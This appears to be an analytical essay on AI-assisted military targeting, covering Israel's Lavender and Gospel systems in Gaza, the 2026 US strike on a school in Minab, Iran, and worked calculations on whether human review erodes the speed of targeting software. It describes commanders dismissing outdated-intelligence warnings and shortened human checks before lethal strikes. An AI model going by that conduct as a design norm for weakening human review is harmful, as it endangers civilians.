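On 16 November 2023 a strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen family members had lived there before the war, but two surviving brothers said that relatives had moved in, that 52 people were inside, and that at least 42 died. If a fifth of the neighbourhood's residents had remained (an assumed figure), the model would have predicted about three people in the house. That is within even the pre-war limit of five expected deaths, so a stricter limit does little to protect people whom the estimate misses.

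Phone coverage had also failed across Gaza several hours before the strike, so an officer who tried to trace the residents' phones might have concluded that the house was empty. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four of the military's digital tools relied on approximations and faulty data.

From November, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but according to internal assessments, little or no action followed for at least several weeks. The analysts could object to a strike but not stop it, and Israel's devil's advocate office does not review individual targets.

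### Targets who had left

An alert from Where's Daddy? could be good evidence that someone had just come home, but not that the person would still be there hours later. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but moved to another house before the air force bombed the first one at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family home where the intended target turned out to be absent.

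The New York Times found a similar case from mid-November 2023. Officers had last checked the location of a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours before the strike. The strike killed two women, and the target survived because he had left. Both strikes would have passed a final check that only confirmed the building's coordinates.

After strikes on junior militants, the military also reportedly stopped checking whom it had killed. One source told Local Call that officers learned from the air force whether the building had blown up, and then moved on. Eleven officers involved in target selection told the New York Times that even formal reviews rarely tried to count the civilian dead. The military therefore had little way to discover that its estimates were wrong, or that a target it had recorded as struck was alive elsewhere.

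### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Later reporting has added witnesses and some detail about pressure from senior leadership. In *‘NAZA’*, whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary of the same name, for which they interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers. One officer recalled hundreds of cases of listening to a family's ordinary life, including prayers and a crying baby, before approving a strike on them. Abraham and Szor conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional, whereas most earlier reporting described permissive rules and poor checks.

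Abraham had already published some of these soldiers' testimony, so adding the 24 people in the film to the six who described Lavender would probably count some people twice. The New York Times account is stronger confirmation because a different team of journalists gathered it and checked documents, although some of its witnesses could also have spoken to Abraham.

Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the software made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) summarises one scene from the +972 investigation. Two days into the war, chief of staff Herzi Halevi reportedly told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000,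 and Halevi answered that these were the approved targets. If the account is accurate, the approval process briefly limited the pace of strikes, and the prime minister objected to it for that reason.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces published their fullest reply in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF (2024) call it completely false that the systems select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike unlawfully. They say that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, that Lavender is a database that organises existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and that neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target. They argue that both make analysis more precise and less prone to error, and that the military needs such tools because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides its assets among civilians.

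According to the reply, a trained analyst independently examines the basis for a suggestion and decides whether the object or person meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian, policy and operational advice. The procedures described in the reply also require feasible precautions and a separate assessment of each strike's military advantage and expected civilian harm, so commanders may not approve strikes by category.

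In its statement to The Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It added that commanders must judge proportionality on the information available before a strike, not on its results. The IDF told The New York Times that the war was unprecedented, and that Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians affected which precautions were feasible. It also said that relying solely on Lavender was never policy, and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

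The military also rejected the film, describing it as "a distorted, misleading and disingenuous picture" of how the military plans strikes, as quoted in *The language of extermination* (Kampmark, 2026). *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, in The Jerusalem Post, includes an interview arguing that the military's AI helps reduce collateral damage.

### Where the two accounts conflict

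Both sides say that the military used Gospel and Lavender, that people approved the strikes, and that the rules of engagement changed after 7 October. The military's statement to the New York Times did not address questions about the civilian-presence model, leaving that part of the testimony without a specific denial.

They disagree on these points:

- whether Lavender scored people or only stored and linked information about them
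- whether commanders told officers to act on its output without examining the evidence
- whether analysts independently verified every target
- whether anyone weighed the expected civilian harm of each strike, or officers only checked it against a fixed number.

The military's denial about Lavender's function is hard to reconcile with a lecture that one of its commanders gave in 2023. The commander, who headed the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a program that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The commander said that staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The army had first used the program in 2021. The commander may have been describing a different program from Lavender, or one that the military had since dropped.

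On verification, much of the military's reply describes what the procedures require, while the soldiers describe what they and their colleagues did. Both could be accurate if some units ignored the procedures, which would fit the variation that Kingsley found. But Abraham's sources said the army authorised the shortcut, and the military said superiors would have stopped it, which cannot both be true of the same unit at the same time. I find the testimony of a shortcut credible because two teams of reporters heard about it, but I am less confident that it was official policy across the army.

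### Records that would settle it

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a London defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims unless the military gives full access to its systems. The most useful records would be fairly specific:

- the order that approved wider use of Lavender, and the worksheets from the sample check, with the score threshold and the definition of a correct result
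- software logs of when each reviewer opened and approved a case, and which intelligence reports the reviewer read
- dated records of every change to the score threshold and the civilian-death limits
- for each strike, the expected number of civilians, the legal advice, and the times when officers last located the target and when the weapon was released
- any cases in which a superior overruled an analyst for relying solely on Lavender.

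If the military is right, the logs should show analysts reading other intelligence before they approved people whom Lavender had marked, and there should be examples of superiors sending cases back. If B. is right, the logs from B.'s unit should show long runs of approvals a few seconds apart, without anyone opening a report. Investigators would need logs from many units, because the logs from any one unit, whether B.'s or a well-run one, would not establish what happened in the others.

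Investigators could not establish from logs how many of the dead were militants. They would have to match names in the target files with death records, interviews with survivors, and the military's own intelligence on militants. Common Dreams reports that the military has confirmed the existence of a Military Intelligence Directorate database that journalists used in a later investigation of civilian deaths. A panel appointed by the chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes in late 2024, and it could compare such records without making them public.

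Investigators would also need the soldiers to explain what the logs leave out, such as a spoken instruction to lower a threshold. Giving such explanations has become riskier for them. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA*, reports that the prime minister has ordered that those who spoke in the film be investigated and prosecuted.

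## What happened to approval rules in the 2026 Iran war

American commanders in the war against Iran reportedly kept their approval checks but dismissed the warnings they produced, whereas the Israeli high command had ordered looser rules in Gaza. The best-documented American case is the strike on a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war.

### The pace of the campaign

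US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but sources give different totals for the period after that. The most formal figure comes from a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer made in June 2026 for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Just Security, the officer stated that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes.

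*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total number of targets hit after one month at 13,000, or roughly 430 a day. Dataconomy reports a Trump administration figure of 11,000 for American strikes alone. Some of these counts may include Israeli strikes, and some may cover only strikes planned in Maven. All of them count targets that forces hit. None of these sources counts the nominations that officers refused, which would reveal more about the approval step.

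### From naval building to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stands on the same block as a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its building used to be part of that base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Officials told the newspaper that the building had not always been a school, and it is unclear when the school opened.

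The targeting data did not reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency gave Central Command a code that labelled the building a military target, and officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. But Iran's navy had never been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles. Many officers shared the duty to verify the data, so each could assume that somebody else had done it. Military planners made a similar assumption before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when they thought the CIA had verified the site.

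One analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times after the 2019 note, but no one corrected its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

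US Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target despite the analyst's concerns. He also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review follows. These are the right questions, because the analyst had dissented in writing where nobody with power over the target would read it.

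Accounts differ on how old the evidence was. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, while other reports say the intelligence was more than ten years old. Both could be true if a picture from 2019 accompanied a description written before the fence went up. In that case, the reviewers had a picture of the fenced-off building but did not see what had changed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that reviewers who did not compare current photographs with older ones had little reason to doubt the label.

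### The warnings

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had received warnings about the age of the intelligence and approved the strikes anyway. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Yuan's summary of the CNN report for China's state news agency, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), adds that both MIDB and MARS indicated that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it.

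Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly in the last phase before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts could not update every target, so they started with those that seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. By 28 February they had not reached many lower-priority targets, and some of those entries rested on ten-year-old information. Commanders put these targets on the strike list despite the warnings that they "needed to be re-vetted", a phrase Common Dreams quotes from the report. Two of CNN's three sources attributed the decision to "expediency", meaning that commanders did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war.

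Commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings for a whole group of targets. Nobody has described an officer opening the Minab entry, reading the warning and deciding that the building was still a safe target. The list may have been approved as a whole, without a separate decision about the school.

Other checks should have come between the warnings and the launch. Vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Albergotti's sources described a further review, in which people look over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. For a long-range missile on the first day of a war, that review was probably the last realistic chance to notice the children. Reviewers who notice something odd can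 ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is also unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

The evidence is uneven. The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times traced the strike to outdated data, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that its own sources called an intelligence error the probable cause. The account of the bypassed warnings comes from three anonymous people who spoke to one network, and the many articles that repeat it add no confirmation. The Pentagon has not publicly responded to it except to say that its investigation continues.

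### The dead

Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to 182. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iranian officials had earlier told The New York Times that at least 175 people died. Michigan Public (2026) put the toll at at least 165 civilians, and Kaine's letter put it at more than 150. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) also gives a total of more than 150, including at least 123 children. United Nations investigators initially found Iran's numbers credible, according to Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School*, which calls the strike the deadliest single American attack for civilians since 1991. The lowest figure is about 15 times the toll of the Kabul drone strike.

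### A check that commanders could dismiss

The check correctly identified the intelligence as out of date, but it only raised an alert that commanders could dismiss. Under the 2018 doctrine, they may not have broken a procedure by dismissing it.

The warning was also too general to be persuasive, because it applied to a large part of the target list. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 targets carried it, and 12 of those had since become civilian buildings (both numbers are invented). A commander who dismissed all 600 warnings would be right 588 times, and nothing in the warnings would identify the other 12. The analyst's 2019 note warned specifically about the school, but it stayed in a tool that was not connected to the target list.

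Linking the two systems might therefore have helped more than a louder alert. Staff could then have held back the few entries that had both an old description and a reported change, with very little effect on the opening attack.

A hard stop on every outdated entry would have been safer for civilians but much more disruptive, and the school might still have been approved as a target. Reviewers had already looked at the building several times without changing its label, so if any completed review could lift the block, one of those might have done so. The rule would have to require a new observation of the building before the block was lifted. One was probably available, because a satellite image from December 2025 shows what appear to be many people playing in the schoolyard.

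Commanders had a serious argument for speed. A surprise attack works only once, and launchers and aircraft that survive it can kill American troops, so it made sense to update the entries for those targets first. Their mistake was to keep outdated fixed targets on the first day's list before anybody had looked at them. Waiting to strike a naval base might have let some crews and boats leave, but the buildings would still have been there, and the attackers were able to return. The New York Times found that strikes hit the base again within about two hours.

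Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The reported warnings strengthen this argument, because a commander who had been told that the intelligence was years old will find it difficult to argue that relying on it was reasonable. The United States and Israel also chose the date of the attack, so the enemy did not impose the shortage of time. Even so, as Just Security explains, a breach of the duty to take precautions is a war crime only if the failure was deliberate or reckless.

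### Did AI cause it?

Early reporting mostly suggested that software was not to blame. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were responsible, but that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. A week later, Albergotti cited former military officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign in reporting that the base had probably been on a list of deliberate targets that the military had built up over decades. According to the same report, the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search turned up the school.

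That last claim is a guess, and it may not matter much. According to one of CNN's sources, a separate surveillance tool detected the changes at the site, but the finding never reached the database. Better detection would not have helped unless somebody also corrected the entry.

The Pentagon had not ruled out a role for Maven by the end of March, when Democracy Now! reported that investigators were still examining it. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal review, citing officials involved in it. According to a summary of the Bloomberg report by Erfan, whose newsletter campaigns against the Trump administration, the investigators found that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, is stronger than that finding, which lists AI as one of four factors.

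The March and September accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "caused by AI" can mean several things. The software almost certainly did not create the false label, because the entry was more than ten years old and Project Maven started in 2017. But software can pass on an error that people made. CSIS lists target management among Maven's documented functions, so planners may well have handled the Minab entry in Maven, where a ten-year-old record can look as current as a new one.

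Overreliance could also mean that staff expected a modern program to catch outdated data and stopped looking for it themselves, which would be a form of automation bias. This does not fit easily with CNN's account, in which the databases raised a warning and senior commanders knew about it, but both could be true of different people. If the alert appeared in another program, an analyst who saw only Maven's screen might never have been shown it. Investigators could settle this by establishing which warnings each person's screen displayed. Palantir could fairly object that it did not write the entry, but the designers of a targeting program influence how visible a warning is to users.

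The role of language models is disputed too. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account connects Claude to the school.

The effect on pace has the best support of the possible contributions. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their designers intended, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. A list that grows faster than analysts can re-check it will contain more old entries, even if the software makes no mistakes. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, accepts no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two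 decades of counterterrorism, and that the jobs were already hard to fill in 2017.

Some targeting experts want more automation in response, such as a program that compares each target with public maps and refers anomalies to a person. This might well have worked for Minab, but it would add another alert that commanders in a hurry could dismiss too.

### What the Pentagon has published

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts normally review all the imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. A year earlier, a third-stage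 assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump, and the head of the agency that wrote it later lost the job. This suggests a motive for avoiding another such assessment but does not prove one.

Hegseth announced the formal investigation on 13 March, led by a general from outside Central Command. It is an administrative inquiry, so any evidence of a crime would have to go to military criminal investigators. The general submitted a report in April, but it went to Central Command, which had planned and approved the strike. An official explained the delay that followed by saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

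Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the investigation's interviews while its forces were still bombing Iran. Once the command knew that an outdated entry had led to the strike on the school, the obvious precaution for later strikes was to hold every other target with the same warning until someone had re-checked it. No public account shows whether the command did this, and analysts who could not see the findings would have had trouble taking that precaution on their own.

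The head of Central Command told Congress on 19 May that the investigation into the school strike was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In early July, AP (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said that month that outdated intelligence was a possible explanation but doubted that there could be a conclusive report.

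In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the Minab school report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by early December.

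## Whether safeguards cancel the value of faster targeting

Commanders in the Iran war reportedly set aside warnings about old intelligence because re-checking it would have delayed the target lists. The military argument for doing so applies to nearly every safeguard. If the advantage of targeting software is speed and volume, each minute of human review reduces that advantage and benefits an enemy without such rules.

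Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". If that is right, a half-hour review would take up nearly all the time between finding a target and striking it. Officers often describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and ABC 17 News notes that whoever completes it fastest has an advantage. ARI accepts this in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), even though it wants a minimum time before lethal attacks.

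Suppose two rocket units find each other at the same moment, and each can hit the other three minutes after approval. One side approves the strike in 20 seconds. The other must review it for at least ten minutes, so its crew is killed before the review ends. In a longer campaign, every enemy launcher that escapes can fire again, so the side with the longer review may lose soldiers and civilians of its own.

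The argument is right about that duel. How far it applies to a whole campaign depends on how many targets behave like the rocket unit and on whether approval is the slowest step.

### Throughput and delay

Review can reduce throughput, the number of targets a force approves in a day. It can also add delay, the time between a nomination and its approval. Hiring more reviewers restores throughput. The average number of cases under review at any moment is

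nominations per hour × hours per review,

a result known as Little's law. If 20 nominations arrive each hour and each review takes half an hour, ten cases are open at once. A force with enough officers to handle ten cases in parallel can decide 20 an hour, as many as it would with instant approval.

Hiring more officers does not shorten the half-hour delay for each target. But two reviewers can work on the same file at once, so a two-analyst rule adds 30 minutes instead of 60. Extra staff also shorten the queue when nominations arrive in bursts.

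The harm from a delay depends on how long the target stays in place. If targets of one kind leave at random after an average of *T* minutes, the share still there after a delay of *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*T*). The table uses assumed average stays of 20 minutes for a launcher and 12 hours for a mobile command post.

| Delay before approval | Launchers still there | Command posts still there | Warehouses still there |
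|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 98% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 78% | 99% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 96% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 92% | 100% |

If 50 of a day's 500 targets are launchers and the rest are buildings, requiring a half-hour review for every target would lose none of the buildings, but about 38 launchers would escape that could have been hit after a 20-second review. Those launchers are less than 8 percent of the list, but they may be the day's most important targets.

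A force can avoid some of the delay by reviewing a target while an aircraft is on its way. If the flight takes 40 minutes, a half-hour review that starts at take-off adds no delay, provided the crew waits for approval before releasing a weapon. This would not work for missiles that nobody can redirect after launch. Officers may also find it harder to refuse a strike when a crew is already overhead.

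### Five hundred targets a day

The Pentagon's sworn figure for Iran, quoted by Common Dreams, was 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or 500 a day. The staff needed to review that many depends on the rule:

| Review of each target | Officer-hours a day | Eight-hour shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, 20 seconds | 2.8 | Less than 1 |
| One officer, 10 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| Two officers, 10 minutes each | 167 | 21 |
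| Two officers, 30 minutes each | 500 | 63 |

The strictest rule in the table would in practice take more than 63 people. If reviewers refused a fifth of nominations, they would have to judge 625 to approve 500, which would take 79 shifts. With two days off a week, that means about 110 officers, not counting extra staff for busy hours or someone to settle disagreements.

A staff of 110 reviewers is small by the standards of the organisations involved. Stanley counts more than 50,000 Maven users, and the Pentagon's civilian harm programme had about 200 people before the cuts. The 2003 targeting cell had more than 2,000 staff, and about 20 people with Maven later matched it, so adding 110 reviewers would restore about 6 percent of the posts saved. The comparison is loose because the 20-person cell worked in exercises and may not have handled 500 targets a day.

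Finding qualified people may be harder than paying for them. According to Jack Shanahan, targeting jobs were already hard to fill in 2017. An untrained reviewer adds as much delay as a good one. A force would have to train reviewers long before a war.

A military could also do most of the reviewing before the war for targets it knew in advance. In *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, Lopez (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said planners had spent months, and in some cases years, refining the Iranian target set. Forces spent the last 30 days before the attack moving into position. Two half-hour reviews of each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 125 eight-hour shifts, or about four officers working every day of that month. Some of the targets were probably not yet known, and others would have needed new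 images and a final check. Even so, reviewing a school that had stood for years next to a naval base need not have delayed the attack.

### Time saved in analysis

Software could free analysts to do these reviews. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. If analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data, as Project Maven's first director recalled, they had about 14 minutes per eight-hour shift for analysis. Software that halved the time spent gathering data would free nearly four hours, enough for seven half-hour reviews. About 140 analysts could then do all the reviews for 500 targets in a day, without new staff.

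Faster data can also improve the review. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. A rule requiring a recent image of every building on a list would therefore take less time to follow today than it would have ten years ago.

In Wavell Room, Stewart and Hinds doubt that saving time in analysis will simply lead to more patience before a strike, since no software can speed up surveillance of a neighbourhood. An officer who receives a finished plan also tends to understand the situation less well than one who helped work it out. When software shortens the analysis, staff lose some of the time in which they learned about the target.

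A force may also use the time it saves to process more targets instead of doing more review. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that US Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A cell of 20 people working at that rate would have 72 seconds of staff time per decision to cover everything from reading the intelligence to assigning a weapon. In Iran, analysts with the software still ran out of time to update old entries. The time the software saves can cover the review, but only if a commander sets it aside for that purpose.

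### What the output figures count

The comparison between 20 people and more than 2,000 originated in Probasco's study. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, and watched one of its exercises in June 2023. These exercises progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The study is about how the corps developed the software and leaves out most operational details, including how anyone judged that the two cells performed equally well. Firing at practice targets also cannot show how a strike affects an enemy.

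Other figures are larger but less well documented. According to an article carried by techyes, an official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the technology took US forces from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and up to 5,000 with language models. CSIS attributes these gains to computer vision, which brought a tenfold increase, and language models, which brought a further fivefold increase in speed.

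Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, repeat the 5,000 figure, but they also put the Iran campaign at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. They say its opening tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that comparison counts targets, the much larger staff of 2003 managed somewhat under 500 a day without this software. The tenfold gain is then probably over what recent, smaller staffs could do, rather than over the most that was possible without AI.

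Stanley's testimony has a similar problem. As well as "from days into seconds", it mentions a reduction "from weeks to hours" in the time taken to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region, but it does not define the start or end point of either measurement. An extra half hour would make a four-hour process an eighth longer and a 20-second process about 90 times longer, so how much a safeguard would slow the force depends on which of these processes it would be added to.

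| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 20 people matching a cell of more than 2,000 | Staff needed for a similar performance in exercises |
| Fewer than 100 targets a day, then 1,000, then up to 5,000 | Targets hit, according to an official, though the last may be a capacity |
| Days to seconds, or weeks to hours | Time, with no stated start or end |
| About 50 targets a year from Israeli analysts, then up to 100 a day from Gospel | Nominations |
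| 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days | Targets struck |

None of these figures counts correct targets or measures the effect on the enemy. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, comes closer to measuring results, though only for civilians. It covers Somalia, where Maven's models arrived in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 strikes attributed to US forces and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before the models arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

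If each strike had killed as many people on average as before, there would have been about 60 deaths. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase, which fits the opponents' argument about scale. But the data cannot isolate the effect of the software. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the number of strikes that used its algorithms remains classified.

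Shabibi also describes an attack during the 2019 raid on al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and helicopters fired on it. A survivor said that he and the two friends who died in the attack were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A count of targets found would include the vehicle as an extra one, whether the men inside were fighters or farm workers.

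### Wrong strikes and scarce weapons

A wrong strike uses up a weapon that could have hit a real target. In Iran, US forces used roughly one munition per target over the 96 hours covered by the sworn statement. At that ratio, if 10 percent of 13,000 targets were wrong (an assumed rate), they would have wasted about 1,300 munitions. Defense One reports that the war revealed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, which suggests that planners at least worried about the supply of weapons.

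Whether a safeguard raises or lowers military output depends on what limits the force. The independent check in the earlier worked example cuts the share of wrong targets from 10 to 2.3 percent but also rejects 5 percent of real ones. If a force has 500 weapons a day and more nominations than it can strike, it hits 450 real targets and 50 wrong ones without the check, and about 489 real targets and 11 wrong ones with it. With the check, the force needs about 570 nominations a day, which software can easily supply.

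If the force has plenty of weapons but only 500 nominations a day, it still hits 450 real targets without the check but only about 428 with it, or 22 fewer. The benefits of the check are then that it spares civilians and saves weapons.

Iran looks more like the first case. The force could supposedly hit 5,000 targets a day but averaged 340, so its limit was something other than the number of nominations the software could produce. It may have lacked munitions, aircraft or targets worth striking. More than 100 aircraft took part in the first wave, and each had to be armed, fuelled and flown. On days when approved targets were waiting for an aircraft, a longer review would not have reduced the number of strikes.

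Cheap weapons would weaken this reply. Stanley wants American forces to learn from Ukraine, which builds millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. A commander with that many drones has little reason to worry about wasting one, even though hitting the wrong building would do the same harm to the people inside.

Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that faster targeting also lets errors spread faster. Suppose an outdated phone list makes one target in 50 wrong, and staff take three days to notice. A force striking 50 targets a day would make three wrong strikes in that time, and one striking 500 would make 30.

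The strategic harm is harder to measure. When Lloyd Austin approved the civilian harm plan in 2022, he wrote that the professionalism needed to protect civilians also makes the US military effective, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lewis's findings on tactical patience in Afghanistan give this assertion some support. But the coalition there controlled the air and could often choose when to fight, and it could not count on either in a larger war.

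Careful testing may help a force keep its speed, because an algorithm saves no time if troops stop using it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model, and then bypass it, when nobody has worked out where it fails. Probasco's team heard of soldiers who switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had dropped.

### War against a peer

The argument that safeguards cancel the value of faster targeting is strongest for a war between major powers. Deptula thinks a pace of 10,000 targets a day is possible against China. At that pace, two half-hour reviews of each target would take 1,250 eight-hour shifts a day. Many of the targets would also move, and the enemy would be shooting back at the people and aircraft involved.

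But many of those targets would be easy to judge. If 8,000 of the 10,000 were targets such as warships or missile batteries in open country, one officer could spend two minutes on each. The other 2,000, in or near towns, could still get two half-hour reviews each. This would take about 283 shifts a day. A force would have to monitor the people sorting the targets, since units in Syria reportedly stretched the category of self-defence to cover nearly every strike.

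A force facing a capable enemy also has selfish reasons to check its targets. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons. The side that fell for them reportedly lost about half its forces. Against such an enemy, software that nominates targets faster may only make a force waste its munitions faster. A second sensor that can tell a real launcher from an inflatable one may also reveal that a supposed launcher is a civilian lorry, while a compulsory wait that brings no new information helps with neither problem.

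Jamming can also disrupt safeguards that depend on distant reviewers. A unit cut off from headquarters would have to approve its own targets or hold its fire. Commanders could decide in advance which kinds of target it may approve alone, such as ships and vehicles that are firing, and which must wait until the link returns, though the unit would sometimes lose a real target by waiting.

### Defence against incoming fire

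Defenders may have only seconds to intercept a rocket already in the air. Human review of each shot would cancel the value of the defence, and few reformers ask for it. ARI excludes rocket defence systems from its proposed minimum time, and Talbert accepts that some guardrails must be relaxed when survival depends on seconds.

People can still make the important decisions earlier, by choosing where the system may fire, which speeds and flight paths it should treat as a missile's, and when to switch off automatic fire because friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. Those choices need testing, since an error at this stage repeats in every engagement. Stewart and Hinds recount that after Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, investigators found that training had taught the operators to trust the software.

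The exemption should cover the rocket but not the launcher that fired it. A launcher may leave within minutes, so a half-hour review is too long. But it may be parked beside a block of flats, and a strike on it can kill people who were in no danger from the defensive system. In the few minutes available, a crew could use live video to confirm that the launcher is real and to look for people around it. If the video shows civilians, the commander has to weigh their lives against those of the people the next rocket might hit, however long the review lasts.

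### An exercise that could settle it

The XVIII Airborne Corps has developed Maven in 90-day cycles tied to regular exercises. Those exercises would be a good place to test whether safeguards cancel the value of faster targeting. Organisers would set out real launchers, decoys, military buildings and civilian sites, and would know which was which. They would randomly assign targeting cells to use older methods, the software alone, or the software with safeguards. Each cell would have the same number of weapons and face an opponent that moves and shoots back.

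The main result would be the number of real targets each cell hits. If older methods hit *O*, the software alone hits *F*, and the software with safeguards hits *S*, the share of the software's gain that survives the safeguards is

(*S* − *O*) / (*F* − *O*).

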